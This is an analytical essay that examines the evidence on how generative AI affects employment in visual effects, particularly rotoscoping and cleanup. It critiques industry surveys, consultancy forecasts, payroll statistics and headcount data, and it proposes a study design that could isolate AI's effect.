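Mohsin Kazi, a compositing supervisor at the effects company DNEG, told Rest of World that automating cleanup, relighting and basic compositing would hurt entry-level artists most, because they learn by doing these tasks. Cartoon Brew's report *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI* describes the same risk in animation, where juniors have traditionally learned the fundamentals by doing the tasks that are easiest to automate.

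Trainers tend to be more hopeful. Mixing Light's *Is the Future of Post-Production to be Feared* predicts that entry-level jobs will survive but start closer to the creative work. Mixing Light, which trains colourists and recommends learning communities as a replacement for the old career path, benefits if people believe this. The effects supervisor Eran Dinur, interviewed for a podcast in *VFX supervisor Eran Dinur discusses the big AI and ML changes* (Failes, 2026), also sells courses in AI tools for effects artists. Trainers may well know the tools better than most people in the industry, but they don't necessarily know how many people companies will pay to use them.

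Shah said that artists are only as good as the number of shots they have worked through. A junior who finishes 100 shots a year by hand could finish 167 with a tool that saves 40% of the time. Juniors might learn faster this way if they learn by seeing many different shots and finding out why a supervisor rejects some of them, but if they learn by deciding where each edge goes, the tool takes over the work that teaches them. The effect probably depends on whether someone explains the corrections, and a subcontractor with negligible margins can't easily spare a senior artist to do that.

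Guha (2025), in *Animation in London/Matchmove in Bangalore*, spent three years interviewing and observing effects workers in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Calcutta and Chennai. He argues that the industry wrongly treats outsourced work as purely technical, and so undervalues both the work and the people who do it. Executives make the same distinction between technical and creative work when they describe rotoscoping as non-creative. Follows writes that AI has started with "the jobs no one wanted", although many juniors did want them because they could lead to compositing. If a client sees a roto artist in Mumbai only as a supplier of mattes, it has no reason to pay for that artist's training once software can produce the mattes.

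Some Indian companies now run their own training. FutureWorks, an effects company in Mumbai, has an academy where its staff teach students on live projects, and Framestore offers apprenticeships for beginners. Prasad wants schools to spend less time teaching students to operate software and more time teaching them to apply their skills in unfamiliar situations. These programmes also have to replace training lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Shah credits Technicolor, whose effects group collapsed in 2025, with training many of India's compositors on films such as *Mufasa*.

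## Surveys and forecasts of job losses

Journalists most often quote a figure of 118,500 American jobs. The Express Tribune, in a story about visual effects workers, reported that this many positions "could be lost" within three years. The figure comes from *Future Unscripted* (2024), a report on generative AI in entertainment by the consulting firm CVL Economics, but the report's claim was different and vaguer.

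### What the 118,500 covers

CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in six American entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023, soon after the writers' and actors' strikes. Of these, 120 worked in film, television and animation, and the firm added 30 from broadcasting when it analysed that industry. The Animation Guild, a union, commissioned the report with three other artists' groups. These groups had an interest in a high estimate of job losses, though the estimates came from managers rather than union members.

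CVL Economics asked respondents whether generative AI would lead their divisions to consolidate job titles, replace them or do neither over the next three years. Respondents then estimated the percentage of jobs affected and named the roles most at risk. The firm used the answers and official employment data to calculate a "displacement score" for each industry. It concluded that AI would disrupt 118,500 jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4% of the total of about 555,000.

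The figure therefore covers a whole industry, including people who work on sets and in offices. It is too large to describe visual effects alone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, the official US profile of the occupation, lists only 51,900 jobs, including artists who work on games. About 63% of all these artists and animators are self-employed, and CVL Economics counted only payroll jobs, which leaves roughly 19,200 employees, less than a sixth of the supposed losses. Effects companies also employ producers and programmers, but probably not nearly enough to make up the difference.

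CVL Economics predicted that 118,500 jobs would be disrupted, not that all of them would be lost. The Los Angeles Times (2024) explained when the report came out that a job counts as "disrupted" if AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates a significant amount of its tasks. The firm wrote that its total of 204,000 disrupted jobs across all six industries did not necessarily mean 204,000 losses. But it also called the same jobs "displaced" and "adversely affected", so it is partly responsible for the later confusion. The estimate leaves out any new jobs that AI might create, although 94% of the respondents expected new roles or titles.

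Its figures for individual trades are also easy to misread because they are shares of executives, not of jobs. About a third of the film and television respondents predicted displacement among sound editors, and about a quarter among compositors. If a quarter of companies each cut one compositor in ten and the rest cut none, only about 2.5% of compositors would lose their jobs.

### The 75% of executives

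The Express Tribune also reports that about 75% of entertainment executives were already using AI to remove, reduce or consolidate jobs in 2023. This is close to the original wording, that generative AI "had supported the elimination, reduction, or consolidation of jobs" in respondents' divisions. However, the percentage covers all six industries, including games, music and publishing, and a manager who merged two posts counts the same as one who closed a department.

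Other answers in the same survey make the 75% hard to believe. That figure means 225 of the 300 respondents said AI had already supported job cuts or mergers. But only 25% said their companies had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47% were planning one or in the early stages. CVL Economics called both groups early adopters and asked 214 of them what AI had done. The most common answer, chosen by 59% (about 126 people), was that it had made routine tasks more efficient.

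Some staff may have been using ChatGPT without a formal programme, and some managers may have counted cuts they were only planning. Others may have credited AI with cuts they made because of the strikes or falling revenue. The 75% figure is weak evidence that AI had removed many jobs by the end of 2023, and it provides almost no information about effects artists.

### Scoring the forecast at the end of 2026

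The three-year period ends this month, and one prediction has clearly come true. Over 90% of the respondents expected generative AI to play a larger role in entertainment, and Netflix alone has since reported using it on about 300 titles in half a year.

The job forecast is much harder to check. CVL Economics predicted 39,500 disrupted jobs in California film, television and animation, but it did not predict total employment. Los Angeles County lost 41,000 film and television jobs in three years, according to The Express Tribune. That figure is close to the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate, because employment also falls when studios make fewer films and series. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries by Otis College, a Los Angeles art college, found no meaningful relationship between an industry's exposure to AI and how its employment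 in the state compared with the national trend.

Counting "affected" jobs directly would require a threshold for how much of a job must be affected. CVL Economics included jobs in which AI would affect "a sufficient number of tasks", but did not specify the number. If software took over making mattes and removing objects, it would affect two of the twelve duties in the British standard for junior 2D artists, or 17%. Every such job would count as affected at a threshold of 10%, but none would at 25%. Counting hours instead of duties would also change the result.

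An affected job isn't necessarily eliminated. Combining two dialogue editors' jobs into one affects two jobs and eliminates one. Replacing a roto artist's job with a new one correcting AI mattes affects one job and eliminates none. If companies merged half of the 118,500 jobs in pairs and replaced the other half one for one, the industry would lose about 29,600 jobs, a quarter of the forecast number, and the forecast would still be correct. It would also be correct if all or none of the jobs disappeared, so payroll figures can't disprove it. The best test would be to ask the same managers what happened to the job titles they had named.

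### Work already lost and work people fear losing

Newer surveys have asked workers, but many measure fear or general hardship. For *The Show Must Go On Even When You Can't*, Filmustage asked film workers whether they had already lost work to AI. Animation Magazine reported what the Animation Guild's members expected. In Britain, Bectu's *Prospect members’ survey 2026* (2026) gives results for Prospect, the larger union that includes Bectu, the media workers' union. The Film and TV Charity, also in Britain, asked people in the industry about money and work. Adobe surveyed creative workers more broadly for *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026).

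| Survey | Respondents | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmustage | 1,000 US film workers, online, July 2026 | 4 in 10 had lost work or income to AI | Experienced loss, as workers explain it |
| Animation Guild | Members, March 2024 | 61% "extremely concerned" about AI's effect on job prospects | Expected loss |
| Prospect | 5,821 responses across all its sectors, 2026 | 50% felt less secure at work, up from 26% in 2024 | Insecurity from any cause |
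| Film and TV Charity | Over 2,000 industry workers | 22% in "sustained worklessness" | Lost work from any cause |
| Adobe | 1,433 creative professionals and creators, published June 2026 | "Redistribution rather than replacement" | Changes in creative work generally |

None of these headline results is for effects artists alone. Filmustage comes closest to measuring jobs lost to AI, but losing "work or income" could mean anything from losing a whole career to losing one booking. If four in ten workers each lost a tenth of their income, the workforce would have lost about 4%. The Film and TV Charity defined sustained worklessness as being out of work when surveyed and having worked for less than three months in the past year. Freelancers also rarely learn why a company didn't call them back, and with so much unemployment, some workers will blame AI for jobs lost because nobody commissioned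 the programme.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Filmustage does not explain how it recruited respondents, and people who have lost work may be more willing to answer questions about it. For example, if one in five film workers had lost work to AI and they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 43% of the sample. The survey also found that 38% of men and 25% of women had recommended firing someone because AI could do the job. These figures seem far too high for an industry in which most people don't hire or fire anyone.

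Losses were more common among respondents under 30 (48%) than among those aged 45 or over (28%). This fits the concern that AI takes over beginners' tasks first, but younger workers also have fewer regular clients and tend to suffer more in any downturn.

Filmustage, which sells AI software for planning film shoots, concludes from a survey that adopting AI protects a worker's income. The results don't support this, because Filmustage also reports that most of the workers who had lost income to AI were using it themselves. They may have adopted it after losing work, but a single survey can't show which came first.

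It is clearer what the Animation Guild's results measure. As well as the 61% who were extremely concerned, 67% did not feel favourably about generative AI at work. These answers are good evidence that animators were worried in early 2024, but they predate many of the tools now in use and don't show how many jobs will be lost. Prospect's figures are even less specific, since they cover all the union's sectors and half of the respondents were most concerned about the cost of living. Queen Mary University of London's map of Bectu members' concerns groups visual effects with costume, props and other design departments. It lists job losses as a concern across all of them but doesn't estimate how many.

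Adobe reached a more hopeful conclusion, partly because job advertisements for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. That is a short time to judge such a change, and an advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire. A general sample of creative professionals may also include many designers and social media creators whose work has little in common with cleanup. Adobe sells AI tools to these people, so it has good reason to prefer the conclusion that AI redistributes work rather than replacing workers.

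Interviews help explain how AI could take some work from many people without eliminating whole occupations. Otis College interviewed more than 20 creative professionals in California in 2025 and 2026, and none said AI had replaced an entire role. In post-production, the interviewees found AI most reliable for tasks such as rotoscoping, wire removal and logging footage. They also described an "automation tax", the time people spend supervising and correcting its output. People who had already left the industry would probably have given a bleaker account.

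### The official projection

In its October 2026 update, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects almost no change in the number of special effects artists and animators, from 51,900 in 2025 to 51,800 in 2035, while total US employment grows by 3%. It expects games, films and television to keep up demand for these workers, but adds that AI can speed up some tasks, which "may dampen demand for this occupation". It doesn't estimate the size of that effect, so the flat projection could combine a small loss to AI with weak demand, or a large loss with strong demand.

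The previous projection was slightly more optimistic. Its figures, reproduced on a careers page also called *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, showed growth from 57,100 jobs in 2024 to 58,000 in 2034. The new projection has 6,200 fewer jobs at the end of its ten-year period. About 5,200 of that difference comes from the bureau's lower estimate of current employment, and the rest from weaker expected growth.

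A flat projection also doesn't mean that companies will stop hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 4,200 openings a year, equal to about 8% of the workforce, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. If companies used AI to avoid replacing half of the people who left, employment would shrink by about 4% a year, or by a third over the decade, without layoffs. Beginners would suffer most, since they enter the trade through many of those openings.

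The projection is little help for rotoscoping and cleanup because the occupation it covers is too broad. The occupation includes people who animate characters and design game levels, and only about 10% of its jobs, or 5,200, are at film and video companies. The projection also covers only the United States, while most of Hollywood's rotoscoping is done in India.

### Efficiency gains of 80–90%

Studio executives have much higher expectations. McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, an article from late 2025, reports that they expect efficiency gains of up to 80–90% in visual effects and in creating 3D objects. A former executive said that cosmetic fixes to actors' appearance, a significant share of effects work, had become fairly easy with AI.

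The article does not define "efficiency gain." If it means that artists produce 80–90% more per hour, each shot needs 44–47% fewer hours, a slightly smaller gain than the doubling in speed that Foundry measured for its rotoscoping plugin. If it means that the hours per shot fall by 80–90%, one artist does the work of five to ten, which is far more than any measured result for complete effects shots.

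A few months later, McKinsey published a longer report based on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, who saw potential for productivity gains of just 5–10% in specific uses that year, mostly in planning films before the shoot. Both figures can be right, since one is an expected maximum for effects work and the other is what companies were finding in early trials elsewhere. But it is wrong to quote the 80–90% as a result that studios have achieved.

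McKinsey also estimates that about $10 billion of American spending on original films and series in 2030, or roughly 20% of the total, will go to work that AI might change. That figure is not the amount AI would save. If AI saved 30% of that money, total spending would fall by 6%.

### Counting what vendors offer

Roland Berger's *AI in VFX* (2026) examined software rather than asking executives. It used an AI agent to analyse 35 sources, mostly vendors' documentation, and matched 313 advertised capabilities to 82 steps in visual-effects production. It found the strongest signs of automation in rotoscoping, cleanup, plate preparation and similar work. Supervision, art direction and consistency between shots were much less exposed.

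This ranking agrees with what artists and company heads have described, but it counts the capabilities that vendors claim to offer. An unreliable function advertised by ten companies can therefore count for more than one excellent tool. Roland Berger acknowledges part of this problem, saying that some steps appear to have many capabilities because of a single vendor.

The firm says AI does best where the work is clearly defined and someone can check the result against a known reference. This description fits rotoscoping better than cleanup, which often has no such reference.

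Roland Berger's analysis suggests that medium-sized effects companies could get into trouble, though it does not forecast jobs. These companies have often earned their money from rotoscoping, cleanup and basic compositing at moderate prices. The firm expects AI to make expensive rivals cheaper and give budget rivals more capacity, squeezing the companies in between. If one of them went bankrupt, all its employees would lose their jobs, including supervisors whose tasks AI couldn't do. Some might find work at the rivals that won its clients.

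McKinsey and Roland Berger both sell advice to the companies they write about, which gives them a commercial incentive to report that AI will make a large difference. McKinsey's report promotes its AI consulting arm, and Roland Berger's ends with an offer to help entertainment businesses through the change. Roland Berger's main recommendation, that studios should redesign how they operate instead of just buying tools, is also the service it sells. The advice may still be right, since software saves more time when a company can automate several steps in a row.

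### Why saved hours are not lost jobs

Even a correct forecast of hours saved per shot would leave out how many shots studios buy, which depends on how much demand responds to price. If a shot takes 80% fewer hours, studios would have to buy five times as many shots of the same kind to keep all the current workers busy.

Another executive told McKinsey that cheaper effects have historically made films look better rather than cost less, because studios reinvest the savings in quality. If that continues and most of the money still pays for artists, total hours might barely fall even with an 80% gain. However, McKinsey projects American spending on original content will decline by 2% a year, or about 10% over five years, before counting any effect of AI. It also expects streaming services and other distributors to keep most of the value from faster production. Both would leave less money for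 extra effects shots.

Saving hours doesn't necessarily cut jobs in proportion either. Suppose ten artists each work 60 hours a week before a deadline and software saves 20% of the total. The company could keep all ten and shorten their week to 48 hours, or keep eight working 60. Roland Berger suggests several uses for the spare time, including more revisions, earlier involvement by supervisors and a "lower-cost delivery model", which would probably mean fewer people.

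### Why people may not answer frankly

Executives have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's effect on jobs. They may exaggerate it to please investors, or because they have to cut staff and would rather credit new technology than admit that business is bad. They also have reason to tell a union or the public that AI is an assistant that will replace nobody. An anonymous survey removes some of this pressure, but managers who have just bought an expensive tool may still want to believe that it works.

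Union members can strengthen their case for protection by reporting serious fears, and many probably do have them. A freelancer talking to a potential client may instead claim to be thriving with AI. Workers also have a good reason to underreport their own use of AI. Otis College found that many creative workers hide their use because they fear losing their jobs, and nearly half of Filmustage's respondents admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own. If a roto artist uses AI to finish a two-day matte in one day but bills for two, the client's records won't show the saving, and the artist has no lost work to report in a survey.

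## What employment counts show

Counts of workers don't depend on what managers or artists believe about AI. Visual effects has no official worldwide count, but one researcher has compiled an approximate one from public profiles, and governments publish payroll figures for the wider film industry. Employment has fallen substantially in several places, but most of the fall came before generative tools produced much finished work. The counts are too broad to show what has happened to roto artists since then.

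### The World Atlas

The 2025 edition of Joseph Bell's Visual Effects and Animation World Atlas, which appears to be the latest, covers about 120,000 people at 2,450 companies. According to Animation UK's *The VFX and Animation World Atlas reveals global growth* (2025), the workforce grew by 9.3% in the second half of 2024 and shrank by 7.6% in the first half of 2025. Together, these changes amount to a net gain of about 1% over the year (1.093 × 0.924 ≈ 1.01).

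These figures end in June 2025, a month before Netflix announced its AI sequence in *The Eternaut*, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of generative AI's effect on jobs.

For *Visual Effects World Atlas 2024*, Bell (2024) gathers job titles, cities and employers from company websites and social media. Bell explains that such data can't show whether a person was working at the time. A freelance compositor whose contract ended in March may still list the company in September. If she has seven months of paid work in a year instead of 12, the Atlas still counts her as one person. Bell also warns that changes in a company's headcount take time to appear. Suppose a tenth of all artists lost their jobs on the same day and updated their profiles at a steady rate, after six months on average. Three months after the layoffs, the count would have fallen by only about 4%.

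The Atlas also undercounts people in countries where few workers keep profiles in English. The companies didn't check the figures, since many of them treat staff numbers as confidential. We also can't measure growth by comparing editions, because the 2024 edition, which covered about 55,000 people at 560 companies, left out companies that do only animation.

### How many people trace and paint

One advantage of the 2024 edition for this subject is that it divides people by department. It lists 5,018 people in rotoscoping and paint (the cleanup artists), with 4,606 of them (92%) in India and only 110 in Britain. India's share is in line with Bell's later estimate for Hollywood's rotoscoping. The true number of cleanup artists is probably higher, since another 2,305 people in India had the general title of VFX artist, and some of them must also trace mattes.

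Of the nearly 59,000 people in that table, 8.5% worked in rotoscoping or paint. If half of them lost their jobs and nothing else changed, the worldwide count would fall by 4.3%, which is less than either of the half-yearly changes in the 2025 edition. The industry total could therefore stay within its normal range even if AI eliminated half of the jobs most exposed to it. The same loss would be much easier to see in India, where almost one in four effects workers worked in rotoscoping or paint.

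India's workforce was still growing in mid-2025. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) lists India, France, Australia and New Zealand as the major markets for Hollywood work that grew over the year. Another article in the magazine, citing the Atlas, reports that six of the ten fastest-growing hubs were Indian. This is fairly good evidence against mass losses among roto artists by that date, though growth in compositing could have hidden a smaller decline.

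### American film payrolls

The US government counts jobs on company payrolls every month. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), film and video production had 49,000 fewer jobs in February 2026 than ten years earlier, a fall of 21%. But employment didn't decline steadily over the decade. It recovered from the pandemic, rose to a peak of 289,100 in October 2022 and then fell in two stages:

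| February | Jobs in film and video production | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 277,500 | +19% |
| 2023 | 235,400 | −15% |
| 2024 | 232,800 | −1% |
| 2025 | 197,300 | −15% |
| 2026 | 185,200 | −6% |

The industry lost 55,700 jobs between October 2022 and January 2023. Lower spending is a more likely cause than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the middle of that period. Bell writes that demand for effects reached a record in 2022 and that the big Hollywood studios then commissioned far fewer projects. ChatGPT couldn't remove a wire from a shot, and few film companies could have reorganised around it within weeks. The strikes didn't cause the drop either, because the writers didn't walk out until May 2023.

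The strikes caused a further fall, to 204,100 jobs in October 2023. Part of the fall was temporary because payroll counts leave out people on strike, and the number had recovered to 232,800 by February 2024.

The second big drop, of 35,500 jobs, came over the following year. The strikes had ended, and generative video was still rare in finished shots. The decline then slowed to 6% in the year when Netflix and other studios began to use the tools more widely. If AI had been the main cause, the losses should have sped up as the tools improved. AI may still have had a smaller effect by holding back a recovery.

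Monthly figures are also erratic, so the apparent trend can depend on which month is compared. Employment rose by 1.8% between January 2025 and January 2026, but fell by 6.1% between February 2025 and February 2026. The February 2026 figure was still preliminary.

The series for film and video production probably misses most visual-effects companies, because the American industry classification has a separate category for companies that mainly provide post-production services, including effects. The series measures how busy the effects companies' clients are, which affects how many shots those companies can sell.

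### Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's employment figures combine film and sound recording, so they include cinemas and music studios as well as post-production companies. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026) shows that the yearly average fell from 149,900 jobs in 2022 to 109,800 in 2023, hardly changed in 2024, and fell again to 101,100 in 2025. More than four fifths of the loss had happened by 2023.

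The most widely reported recent figure is a loss of 6,700 jobs in the county in the year to May 2026. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* reported it under a headline about AI reshaping production. To support that connection, the article cites the news site BeInCrypto on filmmakers who claim to have cut animation costs by up to 90%. It gives no evidence linking those savings to the county's job losses.

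One month earlier, the loss over the year had been only 2,200 jobs, or 2.2%, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026). The county lost 4,000 film and sound jobs between March and April. Companies rarely adopt new software that abruptly, so the end of a few large productions is a more plausible explanation for the drop.

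Statisticians also revise these figures heavily. In December 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2025) showed 111,000 to 114,000 jobs in each month from May to September. By April 2026, the average for all of 2025 was 101,100. Lower counts in the other months could explain some of the gap, but the revision was probably larger than the 6,700 jobs that made the headlines.

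The county's job count excludes self-employed people, so the payroll figures don't change when a studio stops hiring a freelance cleanup artist. Most American effects artists and animators are self-employed.

### Tax rebates that move work

Governments pay studios to have their effects made locally, and these rebates can change the price of a shot more than AI does. Since 2025, Britain has returned a net 29.25% of eligible spending on effects, while the software in the earlier model cut the price of a shot by 18%. A British company could therefore lose jobs to France or gain them from Canada without any change in how effects are made.

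A prediction in Bell's 2024 Atlas tests this explanation. Quebec was introducing a cap on the effects spending that qualified for its rebates, while France and Australia had just made theirs more generous, so Bell expected work to move from Quebec to those two countries. A year later, both were among the few major markets that had grown, and Canada was not. One successful prediction doesn't prove that rebates caused the change, but nobody has made a comparably specific prediction about AI and then confirmed it with a headcount.

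Even the timing of a rebate can cause a slump. British companies could claim the higher rate on spending from January 2025, but Parliament didn't confirm it until late March, and Animation UK reports that many productions put off decisions in the meantime. In a later survey by UK Screen Alliance, the trade body for British effects companies, 71% of members said they had received more enquiries since the change. This suggests that some of the missing work was only delayed, although enquiries don't always lead to jobs, and the alliance campaigned for the rebate and also sponsors the Atlas.

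Britain's workforce already fluctuated widely before generative AI. Neil Hatton, who runs the alliance, writes in the 2024 Atlas that it numbered 10,680 people in 2019, 7,410 during the pandemic and 9,160 in 2022, based on surveys and company accounts. The alliance's members then expected the workforce to shrink by up to 40% during 2023. Someone who saw only the 2022 and 2023 figures could easily have blamed the new image generators for a drop of that size, which would be more than 3,000 jobs.

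### Technicolor's collapse

Technicolor, which owned the effects companies MPC and The Mill, collapsed in February 2025. A smaller company, Jellyfish Pictures, closed in March. The two closures eliminated about 500 jobs in Britain. Technicolor's closure also displaced up to 2,000 people in Bengaluru, India, according to AnimationXpress' *FICCI EY Report 2026*, which draws on an annual report by the Indian business federation FICCI and the consulting firm EY.

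Those 2,500 jobs are a large part of the worldwide decline. If the Atlas's figure of 120,000 people is for June 2025, a 7.6% fall means the count had dropped by about 9,900 since December. The closures in Britain and Bengaluru would equal a quarter of that, not counting MPC's staff in Montreal. Some of the people who lost their jobs would still be in the count, because they had found new jobs within months or hadn't updated their profiles.

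The match is closer in London, where the Atlas shows a fall of 5.1%, or about 570 people, to 10,564. The two closures could explain most of that decline, even if some of the 500 lost British jobs were outside London.

Technicolor's closures in Britain and Bengaluru show how fragile effects companies are, but they are poor evidence that software had replaced the people who worked there. Automation should remove some kinds of work before others, whereas a bankruptcy ends every job at once. The closures also didn't reduce the number of shots studios needed, and rivals presumably hired some of Technicolor's artists to finish them.

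AI could still have contributed to the industry's weakness before it saved many hours of work. Mathieu Raynault, founder of the effects company Raynault VFX, told VFX Voice that expecting cheaper effects could lead studio heads to tighten budgets. Artists would then lose work because clients believed AI would cut costs, whether or not it did. Lower spending and AI are therefore not completely separate explanations, although nobody has measured how much of the spending decline came from such expectations.

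### India's 14% fall

The 14% fall in Indian visual effects in 2024 refers to the value of the business, not the number of workers. AnimationXpress' *FICCI EY Report 2025* takes the figure from the previous year's report by FICCI and EY. The report attributes the fall to a 10% drop in worldwide production, the lingering effects of the strikes and slower growth in streaming services' spending, which meant fewer foreign projects came to India.

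Employment may have fallen less than revenue. Indian filmmakers used more effects that year, which kept studios active, but they paid less than foreign clients. If an artist moves from an American series to an Indian film billed at half the price per shot, the company's revenue falls while the artist stays just as busy.

Revenue from animation and effects rose by 1.6% in 2025, but employment may have fallen. Studios produced more films and series, but clients paid less for effects work. Indian companies responded by using AI in rotoscoping, cleanup and several other tasks, where it saved up to 40% of the time. For example, suppose revenue rises by 2% while the price of a shot falls by 10%. Companies then deliver 13% more shots. If AI saves 20% of the hours in an average shot, total hours still fall by 9%, so the industry needs fewer people even though its revenue has grown.

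According to the report, companies adopted AI to offset lower prices. Someone comparing Indian companies that use AI with those that don't might therefore find more job losses among the users and blame the software, when falling prices had caused both the losses and the adoption.

### Netflix's layoffs

In October 2026, three months after it told shareholders about the 300 titles, Netflix announced it would cut nearly 1,000 positions, about 6% of its staff. ABC News' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the cuts as part of wider "organizational changes" and doesn't mention AI as a reason. Netflix replaced its head of content at the same time, and a week later it lowered its forecast for advertising sales. According to IBC, Sarandos presented the cuts as a return to the core business of making good series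 and films.

Companies don't always give their real reasons for job cuts, and Netflix wasn't cutting jobs to survive, since its profit had risen by 44% over the year. But its payroll is a poor measure of automated cleanup. If software had eliminated 1,000 rotoscoping jobs on Netflix titles, almost all of them would have been at subcontractors, mostly in India. Netflix might even have hired engineers to run the software.

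The layoffs would be evidence of automation only if Netflix showed what work the laid-off employees did and who or what does it now. The Associated Press does not break the cuts down by department. An earlier round, reported in TheWrap's *Netflix Product Team Hit With Layoffs*, affected a few dozen people in the division that develops the company's app and other technology. That division does not do visual-effects work.

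### The 19% gap among young workers

Economists have looked for AI's effect across the whole American economy, where they have far more data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and followed employment from before ChatGPT's release until June 2026.

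The employment counts show no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

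The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they use AI as an aid.

Economists still disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. When the first version of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has widened from 15% to 19% since July 2025, long after rates peaked. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller one. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

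The 19% can't simply be applied to visual effects. The main exposure ratings concern language models, so a roto artist's job could score low even as video software takes over the tracing. The sample covers only full-time employees and includes few small companies, so it leaves out most of the freelancers who do effects work. The main results also come only from companies that stayed in the data throughout, which would exclude one that collapsed as Technicolor did.

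The finding about hiring is more useful here because it matches what supervisors fear for juniors. If effects companies respond to AI in the same way, they will hire fewer juniors without announcing it, for example three for the next film instead of the usual six. The clearest sign will be a rising average age in the compositing department.

### A study that could isolate AI's effect

Effects companies already have much of the information that a better study would need, since they bid for shots and schedule artists by the day. For every shot, researchers would record the hours spent on rotoscoping, cleanup, compositing and review, including failed AI attempts. They would also record each worker's seniority, country and type of contract, and how often the supervisor sent the shot back. The records should begin at least a year before the company adopts an AI tool.

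They would then compare these productions with similar ones that didn't use it:

effect of the tool = (hours after − hours before, with the tool) − (hours after − hours before, without it)

For example, suppose junior artists' hours per 100 shots fall from 1,000 to 600 on productions that adopt the tool, and from 1,000 to 850 on the others. In a before-and-after comparison, AI appears to save 400 hours. But hours also fell by 150 on productions that didn't use the tool, perhaps because budgets were tighter and directors asked for simpler shots, so AI saved only 250.

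The comparison fails if the two sets of productions were already on different trends. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn about this in studies of companies that choose for themselves whether to adopt AI. The Indian companies that turned to AI because prices were falling are an example. A large studio could solve the problem by randomly choosing half of its productions to get the tool now and giving it to the other half a year later. It should assign whole productions rather than individual shots, because an artist who works on both kinds of shot would carry habits learned with the tool into the shots done without it.

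The study would need many productions, because some films are much harder than others. If hours per shot typically differ by a factor of about 1.6 between productions, researchers would need almost 80 productions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving. If they could use records from before adoption to account for enough of that variation to reduce the factor to about 1.35, they would need only 30 in each group. Netflix makes enough titles to do this more easily than any single effects company.

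Researchers would also have to follow the work from one company to another. If a London company stops buying mattes from a subcontractor in Chennai and has two of its own artists make them with software, its records will show more hours of rotoscoping, and only the subcontractor's records will show the hours lost.

Such an experiment would measure hours per shot, but not how many more shots studios order once every company has the tool and prices have fallen. Productions without the tool would also benefit from the lower prices, so they could no longer be used to estimate what happens without AI. To estimate the effect on total employment, researchers could compare tasks within the industry. A strike or a lost tax rebate reduces work for both roto artists and compositors, but a matte tool should mainly reduce rotoscoping.

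Bell's data would allow a rough version of that test, and even a rough version would reveal more about automation than another total for the whole film industry. In 2024, 8.5% of the workers in his sample did rotoscoping and paint. If a new count by the same method found 6% and the same total, about 1,500 fewer people in the sample would be in those jobs. Some of them might have become compositors or taken a job title that includes "AI", so Bell would need to follow the same people from one edition to the next.
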